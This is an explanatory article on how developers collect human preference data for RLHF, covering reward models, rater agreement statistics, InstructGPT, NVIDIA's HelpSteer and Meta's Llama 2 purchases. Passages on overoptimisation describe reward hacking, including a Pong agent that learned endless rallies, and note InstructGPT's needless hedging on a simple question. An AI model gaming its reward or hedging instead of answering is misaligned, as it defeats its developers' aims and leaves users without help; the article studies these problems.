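# Why collecting human preference feedback at scale depends on data vendors and access to user interaction data

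## What preference feedback is and where it can come from

Preference feedback is information about which of a language model's answers people judge to be better. Developers use it to train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its basic unit is the preference comparison, in which a person reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. Developers get preference feedback mainly by paying raters to compare answers and by logging how users of their own products react to the answers they get. They usually pay for raters through a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters and sells their work.

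Training on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it comes late in a model's development. A language model first learns to continue text from the web, and at that point it doesn't really answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), an untuned model from Meta is asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model that has gone through the later stages of training gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Those stages include imitating good example answers, training on preferences, and further training on tasks where a program can check the result.

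### Why developers ask for comparisons

Developers can check a maths answer or run tests on code without asking for anyone's opinion, but much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked this way. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different commercial model, and asks which is better. No test can settle that, or determine which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, and nobody has a formula for such qualities that a computer could optimise.

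A developer could hire people to write excellent answers and train the model to imitate them. Developers do this too, but writing is the harder job: most readers can tell the better of two poems long before they could produce either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that most later work on RLHF builds on, wanted a method for exactly those tasks that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. One of their cases is a simulated robot doing backflips. Nobody can show such a robot how to move its joints, but a person who watches two clips of a second or two can pick the one that looks more like a backflip. After 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. (The judges here were the researchers themselves; for most of the paper's other tasks they used contractors.)

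Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they report this from experience, not as a measured result. They also tested both kinds of feedback using a simulated judge with perfect knowledge of the task. Learning from the judge's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

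Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook's web version, reports that developers also commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on the eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used in its early work. Developers then usually discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred. The preferred answer only has to seem better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

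### One comparison, from prompt to updated model

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The model produces two answers. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other sympathises first, then suggests a single practice run now and rest afterwards. A rater reads both and picks the sympathetic one. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

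This record helps to train a reward model, which is a model that gives any answer a score. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of the next word. But the rater supplied a choice and no number, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

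P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

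Training then adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scores the sympathetic answer 1 point above the blunt one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores the sympathetic answer 1 point below, the penalty is about 1.31 and the correction is larger.

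The last step changes the language model itself. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model strays from its starting version. A single comparison has almost no effect, but if thousands of them disfavor blunt answers to anxious people, such answers become rarer, including on prompts that no rater read.

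Using a reward model saves human time because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people could make by hand. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reward model cuts the share people must make by a factor of roughly a thousand.

Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, uses the same pairs but doesn't train a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

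The Bradley-Terry formula is a fairly severe simplification because it assumes that a single number can represent how good each option is. Lambert gives reasons to doubt this: preferences have many dimensions, change over time, and depend on how the question is framed. In complicated cases they may even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

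### Why old comparisons lose value

A reward model is only reliable on answers that resemble its training data, which came from the language model before the update. As training changes the language model, the reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on, and training favours whatever kinds of answer it overrates. The score keeps rising while the quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Papers on RLHF often call it overoptimisation.

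When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally endlessly.

Buying more comparisons of the old model's answers doesn't fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows mathematically that standard RLHF can miss the best achievable model even with unlimited comparisons of those answers. The argument assumes that the reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, which seems safe. If a developer fits such a reward model to the old model's answers, its errors will be concentrated on answers the old model seldom gave, and those may be the ones the new model gives.

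Developers collect preference feedback in repeated rounds to get on-policy data, meaning judgements of answers from the model in training or a recent version of it. In each round, the latest model answers prompts, raters judge the answers, and developers retrain the reward model and then update the language model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, with a larger reward model standing in for the human raters. After a single round, training the language model hard against the learned scores eventually drove its true score (the one from the simulated raters) below zero. With repeated collection, the true score stayed positive under equally hard training. Gains faded after about three rounds, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth. The best results came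 from pooling the comparisons from every round rather than using only the newest. Old comparisons therefore seem to remain useful, at least when a developer adds new ones. The three-round figure is only weak evidence, because the language model was tiny (410 million parameters) and no human took part.

Ackermann and colleagues try to make better use of old comparisons, since new ones are costly and slow to collect. They weight each old pair by the probability that the current model would generate those two answers, divided by the probability that the original model would. Pairs that are more likely under the current model therefore count for more. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this did better than standard RLHF without any new labels. But their guarantee gets looser as the largest weights grow, which happens as the two models diverge, and reweighting can't show what people prefer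 among kinds of answers that nobody has judged.

There is little public evidence on how fresh comparisons need to be in a commercial system. Lambert uses "on-policy" in a looser sense, for answers from the current family of models, and concedes that the need for such data is not well documented. He relies partly on technical reports in which developers describe several rounds of RLHF. Small experiments and theory both seem to show that fresher comparisons help, but how much they help at the scale of a large commercial model remains unclear.

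### Prompts, answers and people to judge them

For every round a developer needs prompts that resemble real use, answers from its own model, and people to judge those answers. (Some developers let another model do the judging, a substitute known as AI feedback.)

A data vendor can supply raters and have them write prompts, although the raters can only guess at what users would ask. The answers they judge have to come from the developer's current model, so the developer must keep that model running for them and have its training process ready when the judgements arrive. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the last weeks of a contract without much improvement, and who go on collecting judgements of a model they have little confidence in.

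A busy product brings together real prompts from users, answers from the developer's own model, and people who can react to those answers. Its interaction log records what users asked, what the model answered and what users did next, so it routinely contains on-policy data, which the developer can use if it has the right to train on it. The judgments are the weak point, because users came to get something done and most of what they do next isn't meant as an assessment.

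### Paid raters and users

Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately react to an answer, such as by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing between two answers. Developers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour. For example, they may infer that a programmer who keeps a suggested line of code approves of it, or that someone who rephrases a question does so because the first answer missed the point. These inferences can easily be wrong, since people also rephrase questions when they change their minds about what they want.

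The form of a user's reaction affects how a developer can train on it. The Bradley-Terry formula, as it stands, requires a choice between two answers. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, so training on it takes a method that accepts single ratings. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert reproduces a pair he received, and the two answers are so similar in content that his choice can't have carried much information. Some companies don't train on these choices and use them only to find out which version of a model people like better, much as they would in an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of a product.

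Paid raters can give more detailed feedback than users. In Anthropic's early interface, they held a conversation with the model, chose between two answers, and could add notes or rate the conversation as a whole. They also follow detailed instructions, agreed between the developer and the vendor, that set out priorities and cover awkward cases. This lets the developer decide what "better" should mean. Users have no such instructions and each apply their own standard, and some may simply prefer answers that agree with them.

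Developers can collect more feedback from their product's users than from vendors, and at a lower cost per response. Vendors have a limited supply of suitable people. Lambert reports that buyers must book work in maths or coding weeks ahead, and that even a small contract can cost around $500,000. Each additional click from a user costs the developer almost nothing, and the number of clicks grows with the number of users, but it is expensive to build a product that millions of people want to use.

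Incentives are harder to compare because the comparison rests more on reasoning than on evidence. A rater earns money by completing tasks to the vendor's satisfaction and has no stake in whether the advice works. A user has a stake and often finds out whether the advice worked, but gains little by reporting it, so the users who give feedback may not be typical. Lambert lists as an open question whether judgements made at work carry over to end users at all. He also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, given the risk that this person will reward flattery, a question he traces to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. A developer that hires raters can have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, whereas in a product the same person nearly always does both.

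## How InstructGPT and HelpSteer chose and checked their raters

A developer that pays raters can tell them what "better" should mean, but it has to find people who understand the instructions and check that they follow them. Few developers describe this work publicly. OpenAI did so in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. NVIDIA has done so for HelpSteer, its series of free preference datasets.

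### OpenAI's 40 contractors

OpenAI had already learned that handing the job to a vendor isn't enough. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent the data vendor Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale's raters then picked the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with the raters only 38% of the time on sentiment tasks and 46% of the time on summaries. Random guessing would give 25%. With agreement that low, a vendor struggles to tell a careless rater from a careful one who disagrees.

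Ouyang, Wu and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters for InstructGPT, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. To choose them, they tested how well candidates recognised and handled sensitive prompts, and how often their judgements matched the researchers' own. Those who passed received training and detailed written instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the group small to make this contact possible. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

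The prompts came largely from users. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, a service that other companies' software can call, and it also runs a web page, the Playground, where people can try the models by hand. Most of the prompts were ones that people had typed into the Playground while using an earlier InstructGPT model, and a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts per user, stripped personal information from the training prompts and left out data from customers' live products. (The very first InstructGPT models needed a different source, because people seldom sent plain GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. The contractors wrote those prompts themselves.)

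InstructGPT combined real users' prompts with judgements from paid raters, who were instructed to infer each user's intent as best they could and to skip prompts where it was very unclear.

Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Raters who followed the instructions more closely wouldn't have prevented the hedging and might have made it worse.

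### Why a ranking of nine answers isn't 36 judgements

To save time, OpenAI had each rater rank between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. Ranking K answers gives a preference for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs among them, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, so it must have contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

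The pairs from one ranking aren't independent evidence. If a rater misreads one of nine answers and misplaces it, up to eight pairs can be wrong. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking can carry at most about as much information as 18 independent yes-or-no choices. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from a ranking as one training example and averaging the penalty over them.

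### What 73% agreement implies

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% (±1.5) of comparisons, while random choices would agree on 50%. To save money, only one contractor judged most of the comparisons, so there was usually no second judgement to check the first against.

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each rater finds it with probability a, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

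agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. With agreement at 0.726, a is about 0.84, so on these assumptions roughly one label in six is wrong. If three raters judge the same comparison and the majority wins, the result is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 93%.

An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), provides a check on this arithmetic. Its raters compared summaries and agreed 72% of the time, both with each other and with the researchers. If the researchers were exactly as accurate as the raters, the formula predicts that the majority choice of three raters would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time, and the actual figure was 77%.

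But collecting three judgements per comparison triples the cost of each label, so a developer with a fixed budget can have either a given number of labels that are 93% accurate or three times as many that are 84% accurate. The larger, less accurate set is often a reasonable choice, because a reward model learns from many comparisons and random mistakes partly cancel out. Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the raters with lower agreement rates, which didn't help.

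InstructGPT's reward model predicted the raters' choices about as well as another rater would. When Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained the model on the choices of four, it matched those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's 69.6%. Although the labels were noisy, they improved InstructGPT enough that raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

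Ziegler and colleagues had warned that it is risky to test a model on the same people whose judgements trained it, since the model may have learned to exploit their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second set of raters from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of their judgements for training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They also agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did (77.3% against 72.6%). The agreement rate doesn't show whether the screening test did little for agreement or picked people who notice more and so find more to disagree about.

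### When nobody has made a mistake

The same numbers could arise even if no rater made an error. If 84% of people truly prefer one answer in every comparison and 16% prefer the other, two people picked at random will agree about 73% of the time, and a majority of three will choose the more popular answer about 93% of the time. In that case, the vote removes the minority's view from the data without correcting any errors.

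The agreement rate would also be about 73% if everyone agreed on 45% of comparisons and people split evenly on the rest. On the evenly split comparisons, a majority vote would depend entirely on which three people happened to be working. This can't fully explain the disagreement over summaries, because voting would then not have raised agreement with the researchers. Still, an agreement rate alone can't show how much of the disagreement is error.

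Other evidence on how much disagreement comes from error differs by task. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest summary comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. This suggests much of the disagreement came from things one person had missed, although colleagues who talk also influence each other. For general chatbot answers, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two public datasets, one of them HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

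Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a developer must decide why it is listening to raters before it can choose sensible checks. Some raters stand in for the developer's staff and apply its policy to cases the staff have no time for. It makes sense to mark these raters against the staff's answers and treat disagreement as noise. Others supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, so expertise matters and a majority vote is defensible. But when the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer needs to know how raters differ and shouldn't aim for high agreement. Coyne also suggests that raters could act as a small representative body with some authority over how the model behaves, which would require a random or representative sample of the public. OpenAI's contractors, whom it picked partly for agreeing with its researchers, look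 most like stand-ins for staff. Ouyang and colleagues more or less accept this, and write that the model reflects their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

In practice, one pipeline usually handles all these kinds of question. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to show how much this loses. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, which three people judged. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a system that keeps only the top answer would discard one that most raters accepted.

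That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Chua and colleagues also chose prompts on which they expected backgrounds to matter, and they didn't train a reward model, which would give the second-best answer a lower score rather than delete it. The 65% is the more useful result because it shows that people often approve several answers when they're allowed to, which a forced choice hides.

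### HelpSteer's 6,400 raters

NVIDIA's pipeline is far larger than OpenAI's was, and relies more on rules than on conversation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited and managed those for the English-language portions, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for the other languages. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and work experience as software engineers for code. (People with such qualifications also cost more.)

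Each comparison went to between three and five raters working independently. They marked their preference on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero, or declared that neither answer was valid. They also had to justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues then filtered the results:

1. If any rater had declared both answers invalid, they removed the comparison.
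2. They kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the rest.
3. If those three still differed by more than 2 points, they removed the comparison.
4. They averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. Comparisons that came out at 0 stayed in the public dataset, but they didn't train reward models on them.

If five raters give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the closest three are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset therefore records the second answer as better, even though two of the five raters preferred the first.

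This filtering makes the reported agreement hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. They report 0.89 and acknowledge that filtering contributes to it. The contribution could be very large. If three raters clicked at random, the third rule (read as a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest rating) would remove about 72% of the comparisons, and the remaining ratings would have a kappa of roughly 0.8. With five random raters, the rule would never remove a comparison, because at least three of the five ratings must fall on the same side of the scale, where no two options are more than 2 points apart. Kappa would still be between 0.8 and 0.9.

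The reward models trained on the HelpSteer raters' judgements work well, so the raters clearly weren't clicking at random, but the kappa doesn't show this. The share of comparisons and ratings discarded would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues don't give it where they set out the rules.

The reward models are better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, on several preference datasets and tested the results on JudgeBench, which measures how often a model picks the correct answer from a pair. Training on the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference (9,125 comparisons, with similar rules) gave 68.6%, while training on the English portions of HelpSteer3 gave 73.7%. Two rival datasets gave 64.9% and 66.9%. HelpSteer3 differs from HelpSteer2 in size, prompts and raters, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better raters.

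RLHF with the English reward model raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

High agreement among raters didn't prevent shared bias. Wang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could tell a correct answer from one with an error planted in it. The English model chose correctly 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The model trained on the other languages fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, even though its raters agreed less often (a kappa of 0.86, against about 0.90 for each English portion). The two datasets differ in more than their raters, so the comparison is rough. But if raters all tend to favor long answers, their mistakes aren't independent, and adding more raters won't remove them.

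The two vendors' raters also used the scale differently. Scale AI's tended to call an answer "better" or "worse", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger preferences, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the answers closer in quality. A developer that changes vendors may therefore get different ratings even if its instructions stay the same.

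### Checks, and how raters get round them

Raters who earn more by working faster have a reason to look for ways around every check. Most of the tactics below follow from how the checks work, and there is little public data on how often raters use them.

Gold questions are comparisons for which the developer has already fixed the right answer, mixed in among the ordinary ones to catch people who click at random. But they tend to be unusually clear-cut, and raters may recognise them or hear about them from colleagues, then take care over those and rush the rest. Less clear-cut gold questions risk failing competent raters. If two OpenAI researchers agreed on only 65% of the hardest summary comparisons, many competent raters would disagree with an answer key written by one of them.

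A project can check raters without an answer key by giving several of them the same comparison, which is known as overlap. But if a rater's pay or place on the project depends on matching the others, the rater does best by guessing what they will choose. On HelpSteer's scale, a rater with no opinion can mark a slight preference every time and rarely differ much from anyone else.

Vendors also have more senior raters review finished work and either correct it or send it back. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, NVIDIA used both automated checks and manual review, and admitted only raters who had passed a training course and trial assignments. Review is a weaker check than a second, independent rating, because the reviewer sees the first rater's choice before forming a view. Approving work is also quicker than correcting it, so a reviewer with a quota has much the same incentives as the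 rater.

A reviewer can check a rater's written justification against the answers. If the rater praises the longer of two answers for being concise, something has gone wrong. But a rater can easily choose first and find a reason afterwards, and a phrase like "more detailed and better organised" fits many answers.

### Raters who contradict themselves

None of these checks shows whether a rater would make the same choice again later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many judgements don't reflect a settled preference, because people asked for an opinion they don't have will usually supply one. In a public dataset called PRISM, they looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can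 I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied rater consistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they measured how widely the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random batches of the same person's ratings. A low ratio counted as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, their errors skew toward low harm ratings, and a majority vote can't cancel them.

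I̲t is doubtful, though, that the ratio measures inconsistency.

A rater who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will give widely varying scores within that theme, and so will look inconsistent. The paper also doesn't explain how the 18.6% relates to the counts in its appendix, where 17 prompts changed verdict when simulated panels of five included only the more consistent raters, and 11 did when the panels included only the less consistent ones. The raters scored prompts for harm rather than choosing between answers, and Christiano and colleagues thought people were more consistent when making comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve one.

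Their practical advice is more reliable than the headline figure. They suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats would catch the person who scored a greeting at 10 and then at 100, but not someone who always picks the longer answer, because that person's ratings would be consistent.

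Screening out such people in advance may not be possible. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency measure.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also have a chatbot make the choice and write the justification. In the best-known early study, from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West gave a summarising task to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. The figure doesn't apply directly to comparisons, because the task involved writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. But comparisons that require a written justification involve writing too.

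By 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA were encouraging raters to check facts with a search engine but prohibiting them from using language models. Such a ban is hard to enforce on thousands of people using their own computers, and few published studies measure how many raters on commercial preference projects break one.

Copied judgements are a particular problem because they inflate the usual quality figures. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 86% for GPT-4 on an older test of preference judgements. If three raters all copied GPT-4's choices, they would agree 100% of the time, and the formula above would put their accuracy at 100%. Their real accuracy would be 86%, and a majority vote wouldn't improve it, even with more raters. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it, so the errors would lean towards one company's style. OpenAI's terms of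 use can also restrict commercial use of data that GPT-4 has labelled, so a buyer who believed the judgements were human might face legal problems.

Outsiders can rarely tell how commercial developers choose and check their raters. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, the year OpenAI described its 40 contractors.

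## What Llama 2 and a six-week vendor contract show about volume and cost

Developers rarely disclose how many human judgements they buy or what they pay for them. The best public record of a large purchase is still Meta's, for Llama 2, a family of language models it released for anyone to download in 2023. The paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports how many comparisons Meta collected each week, but no prices. Nathan Lambert, who has bought preference data himself, gives the fullest account of how a buyer arranges such a purchase and what can go wrong.

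### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. That is more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's two public datasets from 2022 combined, and 35 times as many as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. Meta has billions of users, but it used none of their data for the model and relied on paid raters.

Each rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and had to choose one. The answers came from two versions of the model, to make them more varied. Raters also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Most comparisons came several turns into a conversation. Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately, with different instructions, and trained a reward model for each.

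Before each new round of training, Meta gathered comparisons of its latest models' answers to keep its data on-policy. It trained five successive versions of its chatbot this way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had already described a similar weekly cycle at Anthropic. Meta trained its first reward models on public preference datasets while it waited for its own data, and kept using those datasets afterwards because they did no visible harm.

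Weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, as more raters joined and experienced ones worked faster. The first seven weeks produced a fifth of the total.

Meta also paid people to write example answers, but stopped at 27,540. Its researchers had closely examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the raters', so they shifted their effort to collecting comparisons. Thomas Scialom, who worked on post-training for the Llama models (the stages after a model has learned from web text), later said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than on written examples. Lambert reports this in *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects.

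### What the extra comparisons bought

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. On the helpfulness tests, the helpfulness model predicted the rater's choice 63.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 80.7% when the rater had called the chosen answer significantly better, but 54.7% when the rater had called it negligibly better, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

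Reward model accuracy rose as the batches accumulated and was still rising when collection ended. Meta's researchers took this as a sign that more comparisons would have helped further. They may well be right, but the comparisons also became more recent as their number grew. The tests included answers from later models, which a reward model trained only on the early batches had never seen. Some of the gain may therefore have come from newer comparisons rather than more of them.

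The comparisons also got harder as Llama 2 improved, because raters found more pairs in which both answers were good and the difference was negligible. A developer can drop these pairs, but it will have paid for judgements it doesn't use. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, notes that in 2022 Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest stated preference.

Meta used the ratings of preference strength, which most developers discard. It subtracted a margin from the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31 without a margin and about 0.69 with a margin of 1, which Meta tried for answers rated "significantly better". The larger penalty makes training push the two scores further apart. Adding margins raised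 average accuracy from 62.5% to about 63% and required no extra labels.

*Llama 2* also claims, probably too strongly, that a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chatbot, other things being equal. In his lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train a reward model to predict raters' choices and only hope that a good chatbot will follow. Meta's successive chatbots did improve, but they differed in much more than the number of comparisons used in their training. In Meta's own human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 chatbot was roughly level with ChatGPT, winning on 36% of prompts and tying on 31.5%.

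Later disclosures give less detail. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta gave only a combined total of about 10 million samples for example answers and preferences. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, another Interconnects post, Lambert guesses that Llama 3.1 used a similar amount of preference data to Llama 2. No developer of a leading 2026 model appears to have published comparable figures. Lambert writes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

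### 58 years of work in 14 weeks

If each comparison takes five minutes, 1.4 million of them take about 117,000 hours, or about 58 years of full-time work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

Five minutes per comparison is a reasonable assumption. An average comparison in Meta's data, including the earlier conversation and both answers, is about 1,030 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or around 770 words, which most people can read in about three minutes. The rater also has to write a prompt and choose between the answers, although someone who has been in the conversation from the start will already have read part of the text.

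The weekly figures help explain why a developer would want a vendor. At five minutes per comparison, the first batch takes about 460 hours, or a full-time week for 12 people. The last takes about 20,800 hours, which would require 520 people working full time, or more than 2,000 if raters average ten hours a week. A developer that hired them directly would have to recruit and train them within about three months, and would then have little work for most of them. A vendor can move them to another customer's project. Companies with steady demand have less need for a vendor, and Lambert reports that Google has brought some of its raters in-house.

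Fast growth can also make the work worse. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert describes a project for a leading AI laboratory where the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Workers lost their pay for tasks that ran over, and the workforce tripled. This is one person's account, but raters who lose pay for slow work have a reason to skim.

### A six-week contract for $500,000

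Lambert's example of a vendor contract is a small one: about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks.

The buyer must first find a vendor willing to take the job. Lambert compares this to getting scarce Nvidia chips, because it depends heavily on who you know. Suitable raters are in short supply, so vendors favour customers who have large budgets or famous names, or who may place large orders later. A $500,000 contract is small for a big vendor. It would have been about 0.06% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue, which was about $870 million according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Zhu and Kang in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Newer vendors may be easier to hire, since Lambert expects them to build their business on customers Scale turned away.

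By default, vendor contracts often bar the buyer from publishing the data, sometimes in the fine print. Buyers can evidently get other terms, since NVIDIA published HelpSteer3 even though Scale managed many of the raters. But this default helps explain why so little commercial preference data is public, though not why developers won't say how many comparisons they bought. Lambert has also heard of vendors that delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

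Buyer and vendor then agree on instructions and book the raters. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a buyer whose model isn't ready may be unable to postpone the work.

Once collection starts, the vendor delivers a larger batch each week. In the first weeks, both sides review the early judgements and clarify the instructions. The buyer can expect to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, it hopes to see the data improving its model. In a six-week contract, that leaves only a week or two to apply what it has learned, whereas Meta had collected only 14% of its eventual total after six weeks.

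### Why Hugging Face gained so little

Lambert was once on a team like the struggling first-time buyers in his textbook. He worked at Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models and datasets, when it bought six weeks of comparisons of answers from models it was training. The team was using human preferences for the first time and, according to Lambert, was too unprepared to get meaningful gains from RLHF on its tests. In the last weeks of the contract, raters were still judging answers from models in which the team had little confidence.

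Poor preparation does so much damage because each week depends on the one before. A team with a working training process can retrain on the second batch, see what has improved, ask the vendor for changes, and give the raters a better model to judge in the third week. Without that process, the team can't tell whether a disappointing result comes from careless raters, poor instructions or its own training code. It then can't give the vendor useful guidance, and it keeps paying raters to compare answers from much the same model.

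Meta was better protected against this because it could practise on public datasets before its own comparisons arrived. Its first three batches also made up less than 4% of the total, so early mistakes affected little of the data.

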